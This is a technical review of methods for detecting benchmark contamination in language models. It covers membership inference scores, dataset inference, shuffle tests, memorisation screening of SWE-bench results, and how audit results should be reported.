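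## Membership inference: reading leakage from the model's probabilities

An auditor can give the model a complete test item, instead of asking it to finish one, and read the probability it assigns to each token. This is the usual form of membership inference. Researchers call a text from the training data a member and any other text a non-member.

### Loss and Min-K%

The simplest score is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities:

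loss = −(1 ÷ N) × the sum of log p(token | the tokens before it)

N is the number of tokens. A low loss means the model predicted the text well, so the detector classifies a text as a member of the training set if its loss is below a threshold. However, a model can predict bland text well without having trained on it.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced Min-K% Prob in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. It averages the log-probabilities of only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words that are unlikely under the model, while a text from the training data contains fewer. A score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data.

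For a text of five tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.01, K = 40 keeps the two lowest. Their natural logarithms are −3.00 and −4.61, so the score is their average, −3.80. The table compares this text with three other invented cases.

| Text | Token probabilities | Loss | Min-K% (K = 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0.01 | 1.88 | −3.80 |
| The same text after training on it | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.93 | −1.41 |
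| Unseen, a stock phrase with two odd words | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.93 | −2.30 |
| Unseen, common words only | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.92 | −0.92 |

The second and third rows have the same loss, so no loss threshold can separate them, but a Min-K% threshold of −2 does. Both scores fail on the last row, an unseen text whose scores look more like training data than those of the text the model did train on. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) describes this weakness of Min-K% on unseen text made of common words.

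Other scores try to correct for how predictable a text is. A reference-based score subtracts the loss under a second model. The Zlib score divides the loss by the compressed size of the text. A neighbourhood score compares the loss on the text with the loss on slightly altered copies.

### AUROC and the hit rate

Researchers usually summarise a score by its AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing scores, but it gives weight to thresholds that no auditor would use, such as one that flags half of all clean items.

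An auditor needs to know a detector's hit rate, or recall, at a low false-positive rate. Researchers measure this by setting the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 1% of non-members, and calculating the share of members it flags. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) lists the best published results on eight test collections. For a collection of research papers, the best AUROC was 0.678 and the best hit rate at 1% false positives was 5.9%. For a collection of books, the figures were 0.856 and 18.8%.

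On the invented benchmark from the first section, with 100 leaked and 900 clean items, these hit rates would give the following results.

| AUROC | Hit rate at 1% false positives | Leaked items flagged | Clean items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.678 | 5.9% | 6 | 9 | 40% |
| 0.856 | 18.8% | 19 | 9 | 68% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.856, the detector would miss 81 of the 100 leaks, and nearly a third of its flags would be wrong. Leaked test questions are probably even harder to detect, because they are much shorter than papers and books, and Shi and colleagues found that membership scores work better on longer texts.

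### Why the early successes faded

Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% on WikiMIA, a collection they built from 394 older Wikipedia articles about events, which they treated as members of the training data, and 394 articles about events from 2023 or later, which the models could not have seen. Min-K% had an average AUROC of 0.72 over five models, compared with 0.67 for loss.

For the second, they planted 200 items from each of four benchmarks in a corpus of 27 million tokens and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on it for one pass. Min-K% separated the planted items from other items of the same benchmarks with an average AUROC of 0.86. But the corpus was tiny compared with those used for pretraining, and the result depended on the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step. When the rate was ten times lower, the AUROC for BoolQ fell from 0.91 to 0.64.

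Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five scores on Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The Pile, Pythia's training corpus, has a held-out test split, so they could take members and non-members from the same sources and period. No score had an AUROC above 0.6 except on GitHub code.

They suggest two explanations. The first is that pretraining uses an enormous corpus about once, which leaves little trace of any single text. In their tests, the AUROC rose early in training and then declined as the model saw more data, and it was higher for models trained on their data several times. The second is that unseen text partly overlaps with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the 7-grams in the unseen Wikipedia texts and 76.9% of those in the unseen GitHub files also occurred in the training data.

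Duan and colleagues then kept the same model and Wikipedia members and changed only the non-members. The table gives the AUROC for the 12-billion-parameter model.

| Score | Non-members from the same period | Non-members with little 7-gram overlap | Non-members from August 2023 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.680 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.644 | 0.719 |
| Reference-based | 0.579 | 0.677 | 0.796 |

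The scores improve because newer articles contain new names and subjects, to which the model assigns low probability whether or not it trained on the older ones. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) showed this in *LLM Dataset Inference* by replacing the older articles with held-out Wikipedia texts from the Pile. Pythia had trained on neither these texts nor the newer articles, but Min-K% still separated them with an AUROC of about 0.7. When the researchers compared members with non-members from the same period, the AUROC was close to 0.5.

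Das and colleagues predicted membership without using the model. They trained a simple classifier on the words of 80% of WikiMIA and tested it on the rest. At a 5% false-positive rate, it found 94.7% of the members, while the best published attack with access to a model found 43.2%. A check for whether a text mentions a date after 2022 found 52.3%. Blind methods like these beat the best published attack on all eight collections.

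One of the eight collections compared research papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, to make the dates as close as possible. Papers from March were still about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a term from one conference's submission template. The blind method's lead on this collection was negligible, with a hit rate of 2.7% against 2.5%.

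These results show that the tests could not separate detecting membership from detecting a date, though the published attacks may still detect membership. An auditor who compares an old benchmark with questions written after the model's training cutoff repeats the tests' design.

*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that LiRA, an attack that trains reference models for comparison, easily beats guessing on pretrained models. But few outside auditors could afford to train reference models at that scale.

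### Tests with matched texts

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a test collection that avoids the date problem. It covers nine kinds of data from the pretraining, midtraining and later training of OLMo 2. They matched members and non-members on word frequencies and, where they could, on text quality and date. They also rejected any non-member that shared 20% or more of its 13-grams with the training data. A blind classifier of the kind Das and colleagues used had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.52 on every kind of data.

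Shi, Xiang and colleagues tested 18 attacks on instruction-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest scores, had the best AUROC, at 0.68. Min-K% had 0.66 and loss had 0.65. Methods that need no labelled examples averaged 0.58.

Performance varied much more between kinds of data than between stages of training. The table gives the AUROC of the better methods, averaged over the model sizes.

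| Data | Training stage | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K questions | Midtraining | 0.88 |
| GSM8K prompts | Reinforcement learning | 0.90 |
| MATH prompts | Reinforcement learning | 0.74 |
| Mathematics forum posts | Midtraining | 0.61 |
| Web pages about mathematics | Pretraining | 0.57 |
| General web pages | Pretraining | 0.62 |
| Research papers | Pretraining | 0.50 |

With the 32-billion-parameter models, Zlib had an AUROC on GSM8K of 0.99 for OLMo 2 and 1.00 for Olmo 3. Duplication does not explain why purpose-built mathematics data is so easy to detect, because the general web pages occurred nine times on average and the MATH prompts only 1.5 times.

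This is the best evidence that probability scores can detect copied benchmark questions, but the method needs comparable unseen questions. GSM8K had them because the developers kept part of it out of the training data. If a whole benchmark leaked, an auditor would have to find or write new questions in the same style.

A poor match between members and non-members can distort the result in either direction. When the researchers stopped matching the two groups, the AUROC of one score changed by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the AUROC of loss by 0.29 and lowered Zlib's by 0.31.

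### Testing a whole benchmark

An auditor often wants to know whether a benchmark leaked, not which items did. A weak score can be enough for that, because the random differences between items largely cancel when the auditor averages over many of them. Maini and colleagues call this dataset inference. It needs a suspect set, such as the benchmark, and a validation set that the model has never seen but that resembles the suspect set in every other way. The procedure has four steps:

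1. Split both sets in half.
2. Compute several membership scores for every text.
3. On the first halves, fit a simple linear model that combines the scores to tell suspect texts from validation texts.
4. Apply that model to the second halves and use a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more like training data.

With 1,000 texts, the method distinguished training data from held-out data in every tested part of the Pile, with p-values below 0.1. Comparisons between two held-out sets gave p-values above 0.5. The 0.1 threshold is lenient, since an auditor testing ten clean benchmarks would expect one false alarm.

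The method needs token probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) avoids this requirement by fine-tuning the model on part of the suspect set and measuring how much its output on the rest changes, but it needs permission to fine-tune. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also uses only the model's output, but it excludes cases in which the model trained on fewer than half of the texts. The audits of training data described earlier often found partial leaks this small.

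### The benchmark-order test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) describes a test that needs no unseen questions. It uses the order of items in the benchmark's file. If that order carries no information, a model that never saw the file should assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one. A model trained on the file may have learned the published order.

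The auditor joins the items in their published order, computes the probability of the whole sequence, and repeats this for many shuffled orders. With 99 shuffles, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable if the model is clean, so the false-positive rate is known in advance, however easy or familiar the questions are. This answers the objection by Zhang, Das and colleagues that nobody can bound the false-positive rate of membership inference, because the shuffles show how the same model scores the same items in orders that were not leaked.

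The guarantee holds only if the items are interchangeable. Even a clean model will assign a higher probability to the published order of a file that is sorted by subject or groups questions about the same passage. Fu and colleagues also doubt that the assumption holds for coding and reasoning tasks.

The test could detect leaks in models with 1.4 billion parameters when the benchmark had 1,000 items and appeared only a few times in the training data. An audit of four public models found little evidence of widespread leakage. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which evaluated models in many languages, later applied the test at a significance level of 0.001. The test flagged XQuAD and three other benchmarks for instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. XQuAD asks several questions about each passage, so its questions may not be interchangeable, although the base version of Gemma was not flagged.

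As *Excess Separability* points out, the test detects a leaked file but not items that leaked one at a time, in another format, or in different wording. This is why the same test, under the name shared likelihood, missed nearly all of the translated leaks in the experiment by Yao and colleagues.

### Comparing items with their neighbours

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) use a different comparison, called CoDeC, in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. They measure the average log-probability a model assigns to each benchmark item, first alone and then after another item from the same benchmark. The added item usually helps a model that has not seen the benchmark, because it shows the format and vocabulary. A model that trained on the benchmark gains little from it and may do worse. The score is the share of items whose log-probability falls when the other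 item is added, and the researchers treat a score above 80% as a warning sign of contamination.

CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. These figures are for classifying whole datasets, not single items, and the unseen datasets all appeared after the models' training cutoffs. The researchers acknowledge that a high CoDeC score does not prove that a benchmark was in the training data, because training on closely related data also raises the score. After they fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, its CoDeC scores were also high on MMLU questions it had not seen.

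Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested how these methods work under ordinary audit conditions. In one experiment, they took up to 2,000 documents from the training and test splits of four parts of the Pile and audited four Pythia models, which gave 32 verdicts per method. One of the methods was post-hoc dataset inference, which uses a small model to write an artificial validation set when no real one exists.

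| Method | Correct verdicts (of 32) | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 28 | Missed one training split in all four models |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 12 | Missed every training split and flagged one test split in all four models |
| CoDeC | 16 | Flagged every test split |

An auditor who always answered "not trained on" would have got 16 verdicts right, more than post-hoc dataset inference did. CoDeC recognises the kind of text a model trained on but cannot tell one split from another, so its perfect record in the earlier study is consistent with its failure here. This limitation matters for benchmarks with their own training split, such as GSM8K.

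The experiment suited ordinary dataset inference because the Pile's splits match closely. When the researchers compared different splits of real benchmarks, the method sometimes flagged a difference in style as evidence of training. Across all 25 models, the three methods were correct in 201 of 335 evaluations (60%), compared with about half for random guessing.

Access to the model's internal activity has not solved the problem either. *Excess Separability* trained a classifier on that activity and at first obtained a significant result (p = 0.0075), but the p-value rose to 0.0745 after the paper accounted for uncertainty in one of its own corrections. The paper found no contamination even in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated.

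### How small a leak an audit can detect

The missed training splits are examples of audits with too little statistical power. Shihab and colleagues give a formula for the smallest share of leaked items that an audit is likely to detect:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.49 ÷ (e × √m)

Let m be the number of test items and e the difference between the average scores of leaked and clean items, in standard deviations of the clean scores. If a share α of the benchmark leaked, its average score shifts by α × e standard deviations, while the standard error of an average over m items is 1 ÷ √m. For a 5% false-positive rate, the threshold is 1.64 standard errors above the clean average. To exceed it in 80% of audits, the expected shift must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, for a total of 2.49 when the unrounded values are added.

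The next table applies the formula to three benchmark sizes. It assumes that the auditor knows the clean average exactly and that both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, so each AUROC corresponds to one value of e.

| AUROC for single items | e | 14,042 items (MMLU) | 500 items (MATH-500) | 30 items (AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.07 | 30% | Not detectable | Not detectable |
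| 0.58 | 0.29 | 7% | 39% | Not detectable |
| 0.68 | 0.66 | 3% | 17% | 69% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 1% | 6% | 25% |

At an AUROC of 0.68, the best overall in *OLMo-Detect*, an audit of MATH-500 would probably miss a leak of 50 problems. In practice the limits are worse, because the auditor has to estimate the clean average from other questions. With 500 clean questions for comparison, the 17% limit rises to 24%. Shihab and colleagues also found that the formula's recommended sample sizes were wrong in all nine settings that passed their validity checks, so they now simulate the actual test, which gives more conservative estimates.

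A large benchmark makes any difference easier to detect, including one not caused by leakage. If the wording of MMLU's questions happened to be a tenth of a standard deviation more predictable than that of the comparison questions, the gap would be about 12 standard errors, which would look like strong evidence of a leak.

### After reinforcement learning

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning train a model to assign high probabilities to given text, and loss and Min-K% measure those probabilities. Reinforcement learning rewards correct solutions instead. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* that this removes the signal most detectors rely on.

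Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on the same leaked problems. They mixed 64 MATH-500 problems into a set of 640 training prompts, kept 64 others as non-members, and trained Qwen2-7B on the set. The supervised model learned from the reference solutions, while the reward in reinforcement learning checked only the final answer and its format.

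| Training | AUROC of loss | AUROC of Min-K% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.491 | 0.492 |
| Supervised, one pass | 0.661 | 0.683 |
| Supervised, two passes | 0.908 | 0.916 |
| Reinforcement learning, matched to one pass | 0.493 | 0.490 |
| Reinforcement learning, matched to two passes | 0.494 | 0.500 |

Reinforcement learning raised the loss on the reference solutions by 0.56, but the increase was the same for problems inside and outside the training set, so the scores could not separate the two groups.

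The leak still affected accuracy. Before training, the model solved 14.1% of the leaked problems and 13.2% of the others. After training, it solved 17.0% of the leaked problems and 8.8% of the others, so the gap grew from 0.9 to 8.2 points (95% interval 0.8 to 15.9). More than half of the increase came from the decline on the problems it had not trained on, and the sample is small, with 64 problems per group. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) also treats detection in such models as fragile.

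*OLMo-Detect* seems to contradict this, because the GSM8K prompts from reinforcement learning were among the easiest texts to detect. But OLMo 2 also trained on GSM8K questions as ordinary text during midtraining, so the scores probably reflect that exposure.

Tao and colleagues propose a detector for this stage called Self-Critique. The auditor asks the model to solve a problem twice, the second time in a different way, and records how uncertain the model was at each token of both answers. If the two patterns of uncertainty are very similar, the model may have settled on one path that earned a reward in training. In their experiments, this raised AUROC by up to 30% over earlier methods, which did little better than guessing. In *OLMo-Detect*, however, Self-Critique had an average AUROC of 0.47 on data from the last stages of training, slightly worse than guessing.

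### Reworded copies

In principle, a probability score can detect leakage even when the training data contains only a reworded test question, since training on the reworded version may also make the original more probable. The evidence suggests that this effect is weak and easy to misread.

In the WikiMIA test, Min-K% had an average AUROC of 0.72 on the original articles and 0.71 on ChatGPT's paraphrases. The paraphrases keep the names and subjects that reveal an article's date, so Min-K% could succeed on both versions without detecting membership, and the similar scores don't establish that it is robust to rewording.

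*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports a larger drop. It averages results over five models and tests texts of four lengths. Paraphrasing lowered the AUROC of Min-K% from 0.623 to 0.581 on the shortest texts and from 0.603 to 0.549 on the second-shortest. Across the four lengths, it removed between a third and nearly 60% of the score's small margin over random guessing.

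Duan and colleagues made much smaller changes to texts the models had trained on. They set the threshold of the reference-based score so that it flagged 10% of unseen texts. After they replaced a single token in each training text with a random one, the score flagged fewer than 1% of them. This edit is unusually harsh because a random token makes no sense in context. When they instead replaced 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning, the score flagged 4.0% of research papers and 8.2% of Wikipedia texts, so it flagged the edited copies less often than unseen texts.

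Shihab and colleagues tested rewording more directly by adding four copies of each of a set of SQuAD items to the training data of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Word-for-word copies left the strongest signal, followed by paraphrases and then by copies with shuffled words. A paraphrase can therefore leave a detectable signal, at least in a small model after repeated exposure.

CoDeC responds strongly to altered copies of a test. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on modified MMLU text, its CoDeC score on the original MMLU rose to a high level. But CoDeC also responds to related data that contains no version of the test questions, so a high score is not enough to establish that a reworded test leaked.

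Reworded leaks can also spoil the comparison with unseen questions. In the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, accuracy rose as much on mysteries without duplicates as on those with them. If probabilities behave the same way, an auditor who used the mysteries without duplicates as the clean comparison would find no difference.

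## Acting on flagged items and reporting the result

A developer who finds test items in the training data before training can delete the matching documents. After training, the only repair is to drop the flagged items from the test and recalculate the score. Both repairs need a threshold, but errors do different amounts of harm in each.

### Deleting documents or dropping test items

The threshold for deletion should be low, because missing a leaked document is much worse than deleting too many documents. Deleting too many usually does little harm, since searches such as those behind *FLUX* and *MultiSynt/MT* flag only a tiny share of a corpus. If a leaked document is missed, the model trains on it, and the developer cannot undo that without training again, which GPT-3's developers could not afford.

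Deleting whole documents is a problem when a benchmark is built from text that the model ought to learn. Deleting every article that SQuAD quotes, for example, would remove useful parts of Wikipedia. Cutting out only the matching passage, as GPT-3's filter did, limits the loss.

A low threshold helps only with copies that the rule can detect. Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on the CodeForces duplicate pairs they had confirmed. GPT-3's rule, which needs one shared 13-gram, removed 6.09% of the pairs. The full pipeline for Claude Opus 4.5, which requires a much larger overlap, removed 0.78%. Even the looser rule missed about 94% of the pairs.

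Dropping test items makes the score noisier. The table uses the same invented benchmark as before, with 1,000 items, 100 of them leaked, and the same three thresholds. In this example, the model answers 90% of the leaked items and 60% of the clean ones correctly, so the right score is 60%. The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error.

| Threshold | Items kept | Leaked items among them | Score | Bias from remaining leaks | Standard error | Combined error | Combined error with a test one tenth the size |
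|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 100 | 63.0% | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.8 | 958 | 60 | 61.9% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 910 | 30 | 61.0% | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| 0.2 | 750 | 10 | 60.4% | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 5.7 |

At the lowest threshold, the auditor discards 160 clean items, but the standard error rises only from 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the filtering is worthwhile on a large benchmark. On a 100-item benchmark, dropping a quarter of the items does as much harm as leaving all the leaks in.

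The calculation assumes that the false positives are typical questions. To check whether the rule mainly flags easy ones, an auditor can rescore a model that cannot have seen the benchmark. If its score also falls, the flagged questions were probably easier. An auditor can also try many thresholds on the same results, whereas a developer deleting documents has to choose one before training starts.

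### ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's training data

Sometimes leakage gets past a filter for reasons unrelated to its threshold. Spiesberger and colleagues found that at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's 1,000 test puzzles appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. The Olmo 3 developers had published their filter, Decon, and used ZebraLogic to report their model's ability.

A word-for-word copy gets the highest possible score under any text-matching rule, so a different threshold would not have helped. Most likely, the filter never compared these puzzles with the reinforcement-learning data. The developers had concentrated on midtraining, which comes earlier. They have since fixed the error, but the fix does not change a model that has already trained on the data.

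Dropping the 495 puzzles may not give a clean score either. Fine-tuning on exact copies of half of ZebraLogic also raised Olmo 3's score on the other half, though earlier exposure may explain part of that gain.

Developers therefore need to check every benchmark they report against every dataset they train on, including reinforcement learning prompts and data from outside suppliers. They also need to check for each form that a test item takes. For tests with images, Anthropic drops any training sample containing an image whose perceptual hash matches a test image. A perceptual hash is a short code that stays the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. Despite this filter, most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a test about charts in research papers, were still in the pretraining data as text.

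### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. It pairs bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects with the code changes that fixed them, called gold patches. The model receives a report and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its change passes a set of hidden tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks, which engineers reviewed in 2024.

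Such a benchmark is almost impossible to keep out of training data, because deleting the fixes would mean deleting the current source code of Django, a widely used web framework, and of other projects that a coding model should be trained on.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for no longer reporting the benchmark. One was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious problems in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

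- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not ask for.
- The other 7 had various faults.

The other reason was leakage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, a change listed in the project's release notes.

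To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the gold patch and could adjust its questions after each answer. All three models reproduced some gold patches or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identifier, and it included the exact line numbers of the change. GPT-5's questions could have given away answers, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for this. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks that each model recalled.

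The two faults reinforce each other. A model has little need to recall the original fix when the description is fair, but if a test accepts only one function name, the result depends on whether the model knows that name.

By the audit's count, a model that solved all 418 tasks outside the faulty 82 would score 83.6%. A table in R&D World (2026) lists 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, so the model solved at least 59 of the 82 in an average run. Some of these solutions may be lucky guesses or good inferences from a project's naming habits, since o3 also solved some of the 82 some of the time. But a score this high requires solving tasks that OpenAI's engineers judged nearly or completely impossible to solve fairly. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

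OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, because its models recalled far less of it and never produced a complete gold patch. It has since withdrawn that advice. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated review confirmed faults in 200 tasks, and human engineers confirmed faults in 249. The faults were bad tests and descriptions rather than leakage, so a benchmark with few leaks can still give a misleading score.

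### Screening solutions for memorisation

Anthropic continued to report SWE-bench Verified for several more months and screened the results for memorisation. According to the Claude Mythos Preview system card, a Claude-based judge compares each patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability that the model had memorised the solution. Evidence includes distinctive comments and code copied where other approaches exist. The judge is instructed to discount overlap that any competent solver would produce. A separate rule flags long copied comments.

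Anthropic ran both checks on every attempt by Mythos Preview and two older Claude models. If either check flagged an attempt by any model, Anthropic removed that problem for all three. It repeated the calculation across the full range of thresholds, with 0.7 as the reference. At 0.7, the screen removed 8–15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's margin over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

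| Benchmark | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Margin on all problems | Smallest margin after screening at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 20.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.0 |

Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement, and cites similar gains on private benchmarks. But the flagged problems did help Mythos Preview. As the filter loosened and they returned to the test, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic considers this consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some difficult problems that the older models could not solve.

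The screen is better evidence for the gap between Claude models than for any one score. All three models could have benefited from leaks that the judge did not recognise. A model that remembers only a parameter name, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`, can write an otherwise original patch and pass the screen. The card gives no error rate for the judge, and the screen did not cover the other companies' models whose scores appear beside Claude's.

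Anthropic disclosed less for Claude Opus 4.7. A footnote to the announcement said that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held after excluding problems that showed signs of memorisation. The blogger ddxgz objects that Anthropic published a SWE-bench Pro score of 64.3% but did not name the flagged problems or give the score with them excluded.

By September 2026, Anthropic had dropped SWE-bench Verified. Its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results on the Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal versions and has no separate section on contamination.

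### Checks that do not need a match

An auditor can also look for the effect of a leak without finding the leaked text. ConStat (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination as an inflated benchmark score that does not carry over to similar questions. It compares a model's score on the benchmark with its score on a reference version, and uses other models to estimate how much the two scores should differ.

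Suppose that models scoring 60% on the reference version usually score 62% on the benchmark, but the suspect model scores 60% on the reference version and 75% on the benchmark. ConStat estimates the inflation at 13 points, then resamples the results to test whether chance could explain the gap. The method can miss contamination if the comparison models also trained on the benchmark, since their inflated scores make the suspect model's score look normal.

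The choice of reference test matters just as much. A reworded version of the test can expose a model that memorised the original wording, but not one that learned the questions thoroughly. New questions of the same kind would also have missed the MuSR leak, because its gains spread to unseen mysteries. Only a different benchmark for the same ability would have shown a gap, but scores on different benchmarks also differ for reasons unrelated to leakage.

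Anthropic made a simple comparison of this kind for CharXiv. It altered 100 questions or charts so that the answer changed, for example by asking for the second-lowest line in a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that leakage was unlikely to have raised its model's score much. The result rules out a large effect but not a small one, because the altered questions may have been slightly easier and 100 questions give a noisy comparison.

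Anthropic found that its training data contained a large fraction of the images in MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images. Few of the questions could be changed into equally difficult variants, so Anthropic left the benchmark out of the card.

Control benchmarks can reveal a problem that a search for leaked items would miss. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* describes models trained on web pages selected because their word frequencies resembled those of seven benchmarks. On one of the two source collections, scores on those benchmarks rose each time the selection became stricter, while the average on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. The selection used only word counts, so a model can be fitted to a benchmark without any test item in its data. A gap between a benchmark and its control is therefore a reason to distrust the score, but it does not establish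 a leak.

### New questions and canary strings

Questions written after a model's training cutoff cannot have leaked into its training data word for word. DeepSWE goes further than SWE-bench by using 113 programming tasks written from scratch, so old fixes in public repositories do not give the answers away. New tasks can still have bad tests. Anthropic read Claude Fable 5.1's failed attempts on DeepSWE and found valid solutions that the hidden tests had rejected. New benchmarks can also leak after publication, because the next model may train on them.

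Benchmark authors can slow leakage. OpenAI recommends that they put their files behind a password and that developers strictly exclude any document with a canary string. The password helps against crawlers such as Anthropic's, which does not open password-protected pages, but it doesn't help after someone unpacks the file and posts the questions elsewhere.

Canary strings do not always keep benchmarks out of training data. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed that parts of BIG-bench had entered the training data by accident, although the benchmark's files carry a canary. A canary in the SWE-bench files also cannot keep Django's release notes out of training data, since they were public before the benchmark existed.

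### One clean subset for several models

A fair comparison of models uses the same questions for all of them, but each model may have trained on different items. Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026), in *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models*, propose a way to choose one subset for all the models while limiting the share of leaked items, meaning items that any of the models trained on.

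The method starts by assuming that every item leaked, and keeps only those for which this looks implausible:

1. The auditor collects calibration texts that all the models are known to have trained on, similar to the benchmark in topic and length.
2. A membership score, such as a variant of Min-K%, measures how familiar each text looks to each model.
3. For each model, a test item's p-value is (1 + the number of calibration texts that look no more familiar than the item) ÷ (1 + the number of calibration texts). With 99 calibration texts, of which 4 look no more familiar, p is 0.05.
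4. Each item keeps its largest p-value across the models, so an item that looks familiar to even one model has a high value.
5. The auditor sorts the n items by this value and finds the largest rank r at which the value is at most α × r ÷ n, where α is the share of leaks that the auditor will accept. The subset consists of the items up to that rank.

For example, if five items have values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.70 and α is 10%, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The auditor therefore keeps the first three items.

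Cleaning the benchmark separately for each model and combining the results does not work. Liu and colleagues tested this on synthetic data for four models with a 10% limit. When they kept every item that passed for at least one model, 76.3% of the remaining items were leaked. When they kept only items that passed for all four, 36.6% were still leaked, because this removed many clean items but left some leaked ones. With their own method, 3.8% were leaked.

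Using the largest p-value is very conservative. If an item had leaked to four models and its p-values were independent, the largest would fall below 0.1 only once in 10,000 cases, so the procedure also rejects many clean items. The full method, JECS, uses the items with high values, which are mostly leaked, to estimate how these values are actually distributed among leaked items, and rescales all the values accordingly. In one test with research papers and a Pythia model, this raised the share of clean items it kept from 9.4% to 44.7%.

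Even then, the auditor loses more than half of the clean items, so the method suits large benchmarks. The guarantee for the rescaled version also holds only for large samples and under the stated assumptions, including that the calibration texts resemble the leaked items. Liu and colleagues suggest taking these texts from the public training splits of benchmarks or from sources that developers have disclosed, but an outsider often cannot confirm that every model trained on a given text. The guarantee covers only items that are themselves in the training data. Training on a reworded copy leaves a weaker signal than training on the calibration texts, so an item that leaked in that form can look clean.

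### What an audit report should state

A reader cannot interpret a leakage rate without knowing how the auditor produced it. A useful report states:

- which training stages and datasets the auditor searched, and for which benchmarks
- the matching rule, including the normalisation and the match length
- the threshold, and how the result changes at other thresholds
- how often the rule flags comparable items that cannot have leaked
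- the share of the benchmark that the rule flagged, with a list of those items so that others can rescore their own models
- the score on the full benchmark and on the clean subset, with standard errors.

For the invented benchmark at a threshold of 0.2, the auditor might report that the rule flagged 250 of 1,000 items, as well as 36 of 200 similar questions written after the data was collected. The model scored 63.0% on the full benchmark and 60.4% on the remaining 750 items, with a standard error of 1.8 points.

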